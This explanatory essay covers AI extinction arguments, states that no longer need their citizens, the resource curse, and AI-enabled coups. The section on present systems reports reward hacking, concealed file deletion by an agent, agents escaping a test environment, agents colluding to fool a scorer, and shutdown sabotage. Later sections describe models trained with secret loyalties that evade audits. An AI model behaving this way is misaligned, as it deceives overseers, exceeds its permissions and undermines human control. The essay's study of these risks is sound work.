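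RAND's requirement of a deliberate objective also excludes most of what Bostrom and Critch had in mind, since neither the calculator nor the firms that use up the oxygen aim at extinction. People also already understand the three threats RAND studied. RAND's findings are therefore strongest against the idea that an AI could easily kill everyone with existing means, and they offer little evidence about a machine able to rebuild the surface of the planet for its own purposes.

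In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual failure-mode analysis from October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break a catastrophe into steps and ask at each one which barrier would have to fail, without specifying particular weapons. They give no probability of extinction and warn that their scores for different pathways are not calibrated. They distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and from a permanent loss of human influence in which people may live on in comfort.

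A disaster could begin with a machine that has the wrong goals, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, or competitive pressure to deploy. The risk from a machine that acts on its own depends partly on its capability, its freedom to act without approval, its access to outside systems, how long it can keep operating, its skill at strategy, and the weakness of the safeguards around it. None of these pathways requires a machine that is conscious or hostile.

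Their most useful conclusion is about evidence. Showing that AI could wreck the world economy, or even kill billions, does not show that it could cause extinction, because people are spread over the whole planet and many could adapt. Someone who predicts extinction must explain why efforts to stop the disaster failed and also why no group of survivors recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki put this into a formula. Let p be the probability of a worldwide catastrophe caused by AI, and Q the probability that humanity then avoids every permanent bad outcome. The existential risk is

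p × (1 − Q) + the risk of a permanent loss that comes without any such catastrophe.

If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and the chance of avoiding a permanent loss afterwards (Q) were 95%, both invented numbers, the part of the formula before the plus sign would come to 0.5%. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it cannot settle whether the risk is large. But it shows that two people can agree about how likely a catastrophe is and still differ a hundredfold about existential risk, because they disagree about Q. RAND's work on warheads and isolated communities is mainly about Q. Existential Risk Observatory, in effect, replied that Q would be close to zero if the catastrophe were an AI taking permanent control.

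### What present systems do

The second step of the wrong-goal argument, that machines end up with unintended goals, is the easiest to test today. Researchers study reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing the job properly.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst were xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. These figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could be between 1.2% and 7.8%.

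An AI agent told to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Its instructions covered only the space, and it treated the other team's work as an obstacle. Omohundro and Bostrom worry about the same behavior on a larger scale.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in July. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat some of the time on cybersecurity tasks. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A model given a task that a setup mistake had made impossible kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI does not assume that cheating implies an intent to deceive, and it did not find that more capable models clearly cheated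 more. It thinks training methods matter a lot, which fits the large differences between companies in Gray Swan's results.

Cheating can also spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' work. A third cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw an AI reviewer reject it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% of the others. These results weaken the case for confining one AI by having others check it, at least if the checkers can see how it cheats.

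In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the scorer. Faisal reports that agents in this test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the closest case to Bostrom's calculator, because the agents attacked outside systems for the sake of a test result.

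Even so, this is weak evidence about extinction. It shows that training often produces systems that pursue a high score over the task's purpose and sometimes cross boundaries to get it, but not that these systems have lasting goals of their own. An agent that cheats on a task has no evident use for more power once the task is over. The evidence that models resist shutdown is also ambiguous. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instruction stated that shutdown took priority over the task, so the model may just have been confused about what people wanted.

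The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that developers can train most of this behaviour away. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that developers have trained away only the cheating that tests can detect. Nobody has an experiment that distinguishes between these two explanations for a machine more capable than its testers.

### What experts think the probability is

Estimates of the probability of extinction differ partly because people answer different questions. Some estimates are personal judgements, such as Christiano's and one that Amodei gave at a public event in 2025. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in 2022 for *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), in which 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding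 record of predicting world events) debated the risks and tried to persuade each other. The table lists the newest estimates first.

| Date | Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| October 2023 | Other AI researchers in the same survey | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | Median 10% |
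| April 2023 | Christiano | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Only the tournament had a question about extinction alone, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The survey combined extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expected machines to rule over a healthy human population could have answered 100%. Its 5% figure is therefore not a probability of extinction, though people often quote it as one. The survey is also out of date, because its respondents had seen the first year of ChatGPT but none of the systems that now do much of the work at AI companies.

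The survey's two medians are also inconsistent. A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI cannot be more likely than a disaster caused by AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the mention of losing control probably made them think of a particular scenario. If a few words can double the answer, the figures do not measure a settled opinion. Only about 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, though between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of such a disaster.

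Many AI experts may not know the main argument. In Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea that very different goals favour the same means, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. The experts in the tournament had months to hear each other's arguments, but their final estimates and the superforecasters' still differed by a factor of about eight.

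## Why a state might stop needing its citizens

Governments might also harm their own citizens, even if no machine ever escaped human control. Vinge took his brief remark about governments that don't need citizens from Drexler. Drexler's full argument, in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, is less one-sided than Vinge's remark suggests.

### Drexler's two kinds of state

Drexler thought that states had evolved under selective pressure, and he compared them with dogs. Dogs evolved largely to please people, because people decided which dogs lived and bred. States can also benefit from pleasing people, but they have survived by using them as leaders, police and soldiers. His argument that this could end has four steps:

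1. Human labour has been the foundation of state power. Most people are workers, children who will become workers ("larval workers", as Drexler put it) or people raising those children, and most workers make, move or grow things.
2. Assemblers, his molecule-sized building machines, could make almost anything without that work.
3. Advanced AI could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even leaders.
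4. A state with both technologies could prosper without its people. It would not have to control them, because it could "simply discard people".

Vinge left out Drexler's next point, that the consequences depend on whether a state works for its people or merely uses them. A democratic government would mainly stop needing people as bureaucrats and taxpayers. Drexler thought this would open new possibilities, some of them desirable.

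Drexler expected much worse from a state that had evolved to exploit people. Such states have kept people alive because they needed their work, and because genocide has been "expensive and troublesome to organize and execute". Even so, totalitarian states killed their citizens by the millions in the twentieth century. Advanced technology would make the workers unnecessary and the killing easy, so Drexler thought these states might eliminate people wholesale. He found some consolation in this, since a state able and willing to enslave people by altering their bodies would probably just kill them. He concluded that it was too dangerous to let an oppressive state take the lead in these technologies.

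A state that no longer needed its citizens might lose less by killing them en masse, but that does not explain why it would want to. Being useful has also been poor protection against states that did want to kill. Nazi Germany murdered skilled Jewish workers during the war, when it was desperately short of labour. A state without such hatred might simply neglect the people it did not need.

Drexler's distinction between the two kinds of state may also be less stable than he implied. If democracies came to serve people partly because well-treated people worked harder, fought better and paid more tax, a democracy might gradually stop serving them once it no longer needed their labor, military service or taxes. Later writers have worried more about this drift than about states that are oppressive from the start.

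### The argument without assemblers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine rebuild Drexler's argument so that it depends only on AI and robots. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt.

A state that depends on taxing work has reason to build schools and roads, run fair courts and help people start businesses, because these raise what people earn. If machines did the work, the state would get its money from the companies that owned them, and spending on people would no longer increase its revenue. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. Many of these countries are rentier states,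 which live on income from a resource rather than taxes on their people's work.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army. They expect AI to keep improving and to take over those jobs as well.

Drago and Laine agree with the common objection that parents may still want human teachers, but point out that a state with nothing to gain from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools. They also think competition would discourage generosity, because a state that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that did not.

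Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The two writers would take a shift towards figures like these as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is among the best places in the world to live, so we can't predict how a state will treat its people just from accounts showing that it needs them less.

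*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also starts from taxes, in a wider argument that people could lose influence without any takeover. It adds that states depend on people for their security forces and legal systems too.

A government has to be careful about harming the population that its soldiers and police come from, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Replacing soldiers and police with machines would remove both restraints, and with better surveillance a government might stop protests before they began. Officials and judges also use discretion in applying the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the rules might become so complicated that citizens could not use them without a machine's help.

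Elections could continue through all of this, but the politicians whom voters chose might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing laws meant. In this account, officials might adopt each system because it was cheaper or fairer than the people it replaced, without anyone in the government having to be cruel.

The point about security forces seems the strongest, because it applies even to governments that do not care about revenue. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march after local officials declined to order an attack. The regime lost control of the country within weeks. A government with automated forces would depend on far fewer people who might hesitate. Such forces could also help a small group seize power, but they would be just as useful to a government that took office lawfully and did not want to leave.

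### When schools stop paying for themselves

A small example shows how the state's incentives change. Suppose a country produces 100 a year. People earn 60 of this from work, and the owners of machines and land get the other 40. The state taxes all income at 30%, so it collects 30. If it spends 5 on schooling that raises people's income from work by a third, they earn 20 more and it collects 6 more in tax. The state comes out 1 ahead, so even a government that cared only about money would pay for the schooling.

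Now suppose machines do nearly all the work, and people earn only 5 of the 100. The same schooling raises their earnings by about 1.7 and tax revenue by 0.5, so the state loses 4.5. The state can afford the schools as easily as before, because it still collects 30 by taxing the owners of the machines. But it no longer has a financial reason to pay for the schools.

The table shows what happens in between. Its last column accounts for voters by giving the smallest increase in the government's risk of losing office that would make scrapping the schools a bad idea. It assumes that holding office is worth 30 to the government, the amount of revenue it controls.

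| People's income from work | Extra earnings from schooling | Extra tax revenue | State's gain or loss after paying 5 | Electoral risk needed to keep the schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6 | +1 | None |
| 50 | 16.7 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | −2 | 6.7 percentage points |
| 15 | 5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 11.7 percentage points |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 15 percentage points |

Without voters, the schools stop paying for themselves once people earn less than 50, which is still half of the country's income. Schooling adds more to people's earnings than it costs until they earn only 15. Between 15 and 50, a state interested only in revenue would therefore refuse to pay for schools that made the country richer. Below 15, people who valued schooling only for the higher earnings would be better off if the state gave them the 5 in cash.

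Voters can reverse the result. Suppose people earn only 5, and scrapping the schools would raise the government's chance of losing the next election by 20 percentage points. The government counts that risk as a loss of 6, more than the 4.5 it would save, so it keeps the schools. Voters could demand the cash instead and get it for the same reason.

These figures are invented, and real governments also act from conviction, habit and loyalty. But even a greedy dictator would educate people who earn 60, while people who earn 5 have to rely on the vote or on the government's goodwill. It therefore matters a great deal whether people would keep an effective vote once the state no longer needed their money. States funded by oil provide some evidence, because they need their people's money less than most.

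### What oil did to governments

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later than other states with similar incomes and political histories. The same was true of states that relied on other minerals, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. If its income was $800 per person before the discovery, it loses 0.93 points on a ten-point democracy scale within five years, compared with only 0.16 points if its income was $8,000. Large oil finds had no discernible effect on democracy in rich countries such as Norway, Britain and the United States.

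Two of Ross's other results bear on the idea that states treat people better when they need them. States that relied on exporting farm products, including food, which take many workers and bring governments less money, were if anything more democratic. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were also more democratic, which accounted for about a sixth of oil's apparent effect. But the tax effect faded within two or three years. Ross's measure also combined taxes on people with taxes on companies, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a state replaces one with the other.

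Oil was also associated with higher military spending, though not with larger armies. This fits Ross's suggestion that governments use some of their oil money to pay for repression, but the link between military spending and weaker democracy was only marginally significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, because oil states may differ from other states in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They found no resource curse. In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data and models. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced curse since about 1980. They argue that the curse emerged because governments in developing countries took control during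 the 1970s of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

If this explanation is right, a resource does the most harm to democracy when its income goes straight to the government. The profits from AI now go to private companies, most of them in a few countries. A government would have to own those companies, or tax them very heavily, before its finances looked like Saudi Arabia's. The comparison with oil therefore fits best where the state controls the AI industry. Elsewhere, the companies may be the more pressing worry.

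Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested the idea in reverse. They studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. Some of that change may reflect the spread of democracy in much of the world during this period, but after 15 years the countries' democracy scores had also risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among oil producers. The timing also fits the theory, since government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and pro-democracy protests became more common.

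This suggests that people in oil states may gain influence as the oil runs out. The supply of machine labour is not expected to decline in the same way, so a government that stopped needing its people because of AI might never need them again.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that Ross's pattern is mostly regional. Mexico and Indonesia were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, and both became democratic at the end of the twentieth century. In Venezuela, oil arguably paid for decades of democracy. Smith and Waldner think that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there survivorship bias distorts the evidence. Without oil, some of the tiny Gulf monarchies might not have survived as separate countries, so they would not appear in the statistics as autocracies. When Smith and Waldner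 correct for this, they no longer find a curse.

Political scientists have not settled whether oil generally harms democracy. There is especially little evidence that it has toppled established democracies, and most of the dispute is about whether it helps autocrats stay in power. This fits Drexler's distinction fairly well, since what the state was like before the oil money arrived seems to matter more than the money.

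Norway is the usual example of a state that avoided the resource curse. When it discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and an active press. It put much of the oil income into a national fund, which Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. They take Norway as proof that good institutions can overcome the curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it, since few are as well governed.

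Norway is also a weaker test than it seems, because its government has had a great deal of extra money but has never been able to do without its citizens. If oil supplies about 30% of state revenue, much of the other 70% comes from taxes on people who work. Norwegians also still staff the schools, courts and army.

### How people live in the Gulf

Moravec was much more hopeful about rentier states. In 1993 he used the Gulf monarchies as a model for a comfortable future in which people would live on income from machines, as citizens of those countries live on income from oil. By contrast, the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live mostly on oil, and says that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty".

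This is wrong for Oman, at least. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, a single autocrat then ruled each for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Child mortality | Infant mortality |
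| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 (Middle East) | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

Infant mortality normally covers only the first year of life, so the real gap may be wider than these figures show. Oman achieved one of the fastest declines in child mortality in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the oil money and most people remained very poor. Oman fits Moravec's hopeful picture, but Equatorial Guinea shows that oil money alone does not produce that outcome.

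Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised left-wing insurgency, and they built schools and clinics to win people away from it. A wider statistical comparison supports this. In oil states where a mass movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements did not have this effect, nor did threats to governments without oil, which could less easily afford to buy people off.

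So Oman's rulers could afford to be generous because of oil, and the insurgency gave them a reason to be. This is a problem for Moravec's model. Rulers choose welfare over repression partly because repression can fail, for instance when soldiers change sides. Drago and Laine expect governments with advanced AI to detect nearly all serious threats early, and armed drones might make an uprising hopeless. A ruler with nothing to fear from the public would have much less reason to follow Oman's example.

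Eibl and Hertog expect the effects of welfare programmes to last because the programmes are hard to abolish once people rely on them. But they are hard to abolish partly because cuts give the opposition something to rally around, so a government that could ignore the opposition could also cut the programmes. Drago and Laine expect that rulers who have bought people off could always go back to repression.

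The Gulf states also show that being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. These countries could not function without them, but foreigners cannot vote and can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. Citizens are much less important to the economy but live far better because of their citizenship.

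### Whether armies and taxes won the vote

If people gained the vote because states needed them, they might lose it when states no longer do. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to depend on their people for taxes and soldiers. Rulers in early modern England and France had to bargain with the people they wanted to tax, who demanded a say in return.

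The military version of the argument goes back much further. Drago and Laine repeat a theory about the end of the Bronze Age. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had good weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. The theory is suggestive at best, because the kings of Assyria also commanded large armies with iron weapons but did not give their soldiers a vote.

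Modern cases provide better evidence. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions of men, many of them without the vote, had served in the First World War. The same law lowered the voting age to 19 for men who had served. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam, and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

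Military service has helped some groups win the vote, but it has been neither necessary nor sufficient. Prussia had conscription for most of the nineteenth century, but until 1918 its election rules gave rich men's votes far more weight than poor men's. Black Americans served in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was neither conscripting them nor fighting a major war.

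The evidence about taxes is just as mixed. When rulers bargained over taxes in early modern Europe, they mostly bargained with people who had property, and ordinary people waited centuries longer for the vote. Ross cites studies which found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, and that a fall in foreign aid increased pressure for representation in Jordan. He also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who thought heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not democracy, and who saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand an account of how governments spent the money.

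The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered another explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argued that nineteenth-century elites shared power because they feared revolution, and that the vote was a more convincing promise of future reform than a temporary handout. Something similar happened in Oman, except that its rulers could afford to give people welfare instead of the vote. Their argument raises the same worry about AI, since a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a revolution.

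But people may keep a right after the reason they first won it has gone. Britain stopped calling up young men for military service in 1960, and nine years later it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and kept its voting age at 18. People who have the vote can use it to defend that right, and parties that depend on their support will help them. However, no democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens entirely. These governments still needed their work and taxes, so the two cases show only that democracy can survive when a state no longer needs conscripts.

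### Remedies

Drago and Laine see two main ways to avoid the curse. A country can build institutions strong enough to share the new income, as Norway did, or it can keep human work at the centre of the economy. They want developers to favour technologies that keep people useful by making them more capable. In the schooling example, this would mean keeping people's income from work above 50, so that even a selfish government would want to educate them.

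This remedy would be attractive if it worked, because it would not rely on anyone's goodwill. But it becomes harder to carry out as machines improve. If a company could do a job more cheaply without people, the state would have to pay it to keep its workers, who would then be relying on the state's generosity again.

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on income from AI, so that governments could give the money to people or use it to subsidise human work in important fields. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI "delegates" to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

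They also point out a danger in redistribution itself. People have some hold over a state that depends on their taxes, but when they depend on the state's payments, the government could threaten to cut off anyone who opposed it. People with no other income would have to take that threat seriously.

Irwin and colleagues make the most specific proposal, a tax on tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that language models read and write. Companies commonly charge for AI by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $100 for tokens would owe the government $10. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that use AI to make something else, to avoid discouraging investment.

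AI companies could underreport their sales, so the firms that run the data centres would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify the count from outside, they would apply a standard rate based on typical use. If that failed too, they would audit the model with access to its inner workings. Irwin and colleagues have not worked out how to tax people who run models on their own computers.

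The tax would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, not the one where the company keeps its servers. This is probably the proposal's greatest strength, because most countries have no leading AI company to tax. But Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that countries with powerful AI industries might block it. They also consider the objection that the tax could hold back innovation, and some people would prefer to tax the amount of computation instead.

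The tax could raise very little because businesses are exempt. If machines did most of the work in an economy, most AI would run inside companies that made and delivered other things, and few of its tokens would go directly to consumers. Governments would need to tax those things as well, as many already do with sales taxes.

A token tax also addresses only part of the problem. It could replace the revenue a state loses when people stop earning wages, which would help a willing government pay for schools and pensions. But it would not make an unwilling government want to pay for them, since a government that gave someone a dollar would get back at most ten cents, even if the person spent all of it on AI. In the schooling example, the state collects 30 whether people earn 60 or 5, so by the end it has the money but no reason to spend it on them.

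Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose their incentive to do so. Norway's history supports acting early, since its democracy was more than half a century old when the oil was found. The same reasoning suggests governments should also protect the vote, the courts and human control of the security forces while they still depend on their citizens. A tax law is easy to repeal, and people who had lost their influence over the state could do little to prevent the repeal.

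## How a small group could rule with superhuman help

A state that no longer needed its citizens would still have rulers, but perhaps very few. The "rather sinister elite" in Vinge's essay would gain power through intelligence amplification. Vinge feared the deadly rivalry that people inherited from evolution, but he wrote that much of it may be unnecessary today because losers can adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. People who had enhanced their own minds, however, might stop others from doing the same and would have little use for recruits.

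Vinge thought people might build a kinder mind from scratch, but it would help only if it could influence what happened. A machine that felt no rivalry but did whatever its owners asked would make their rivalries more dangerous.

He saw a smaller version of the problem in office software. He proposed research on programs that would keep a team focused and separate its members' expertise from their egos, but warned that in politics such automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". Colleagues who share a goal may welcome a program that sets the agenda and decides whose expertise counts, but members of a parliament fight over those decisions.

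### The first upload and the first superintelligence

In 2002 Bostrom described how a single person might rule everyone after becoming an upload, a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. An upload could improve its mind by running faster, adding hardware or streamlining its design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload would become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. It could then prevent others from uploading, and the world might come to reflect one selfish person's preferences. An upload could presumably also copy itself to create a workforce that shared its aims, though the copies might later disagree.

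Nobody is close to making an upload. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and making a working copy of it would take more than a wiring diagram.

In Bostrom's other case, which doesn't involve an upload, a small group that controlled the first superintelligence could choose its goals and use it to form a world government with the group's own "idiosyncratic values". This case also requires a sudden rise to overwhelming power, but part of the arrangement already exists, since a few people at each AI company choose the values its models learn.

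### Joy's essay and Kaczynski's elite

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the idea of a machine-owning elite to a wide audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled being troubled by a passage in a book by Kurzweil, then turning the page and finding that Theodore Kaczynski had written it.

Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, murdered three people and injured 23 in sixteen bomb attacks, by Smithsonian Magazine's count. One of his bombs gravely wounded Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

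In the passage, Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. If humans kept control of them, ordinary people might run their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would run the large systems. He thought this was already true, but that the elite would gain better techniques for controlling the masses and would no longer need their work, making them "superfluous". A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, while a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out, or look after people so thoroughly, and treat the dissatisfied so effectively, that they became like domestic animals.

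The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, when Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. Joy also feared that new technology would let a single extremist kill huge numbers of people. Restricting the technology to a few trusted hands would reduce that danger, but it would also make rule by the elite Kaczynski described more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe.

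Today's elites rule through enormous staffs that can obstruct them. Kaczynski's passage does not explain how a tiny group could take over the large systems, or stop somebody else from taking them away.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar filled much of this gap in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that seizing or keeping power has always required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.

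South Korea showed how much this cooperation matters. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it.

Political scientists often treat a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side that the other officers will join. According to the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*, democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy (which gives officers an obvious side to choose), professional norms, and the power of many different people to block a decision. All of these safeguards depend on a plotter needing many people, but machines that obeyed one person would not have to guess what others would do.

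A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. If it needs ten people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, it stays secret 90% of the time. With 100 people, the chance falls to 37%, and with 500 it is less than 1%. A thousand copies of one AI model would probably all refuse an order or all obey it, unlike a thousand independent people. A well-designed rule against coups could therefore stop an entire automated army from joining one, but a single hidden flaw could make the whole army take part.

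### Ways to seize power

Davidson and colleagues describe three changes that would make coups easier:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader personally instead of the law. The leader could present this as an ordinary chain of command.
- **Secret loyalty.** People running an AI project could train systems to pass every test and still serve them. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, until it reached the military.
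- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking until they were strong enough to take over.

Hadshar's 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, adds that a group with a strong lead in hacking could disable or commandeer many military systems at once. It also describes a route without a coup, in which one company or country outgrows the rest of the world until it holds more than 99% of all resources.

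That last route would be slow. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world output, more than any company earns now, and doubles its output every year while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would take about seven years to match the output of the rest of the world and about fourteen to reach 99% of the total. Governments would have years to tax it, break it up or seize it, so its owners would need political or military power long before they finished.

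### Testing the safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write rules against helping with coups, enforce them even against their own executives, and audit their models for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share their best systems with several outside parties. They argue that governments should require the AI they use to obey the law, and should buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

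*PowerBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power, and that OpenAI's prohibit eroding civic participation. It also measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether its help depends on their nationality or language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests models with 96 requests that would serve an authoritarian government, including twelve about military coups. Such tests can reveal whether a commercial model would advise a plotter, but a military could retrain a model to remove its refusals.

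Obedience to the law also has a weakness, because a group that seizes power can make laws. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get around rules, some of which came from an illegitimate authority. The table gives results for six of the 18 models. In the control cases, nothing was wrong with the rule.

| Model | Helped when the authority was illegitimate | Helped in control cases |
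|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 70% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 19% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-base | 7% | 1% |

Grok-4 was the most helpful against illegitimate authorities partly because it helped people evade rules in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished much better between good and bad authority. A model that nearly always sides with the rule, as the GPT-5.4 models did, might refuse to join a coup but then obey the new regime's decrees. But a model that judged legitimacy for itself might defy a lawful government by mistake, which would alarm people worried about losing control of AI.

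Audits have had some success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. This suggests that auditors need such access, which a company's leaders could deny them if they were the plotters. The concealed aim was also much simpler than a superhuman system's plan to stay hidden for years.

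Using several suppliers makes it harder to capture a whole army but easier to capture part of one. If each supplier's systems have a 10% chance of a secret loyalty, then with one supplier there is a 10% chance that somebody secretly controls the entire force. With three independent suppliers that each provide a third of the force, the chance that every part is compromised drops to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one part is compromised rises to 27%. Whether this is safer depends on what a third of an army can do. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

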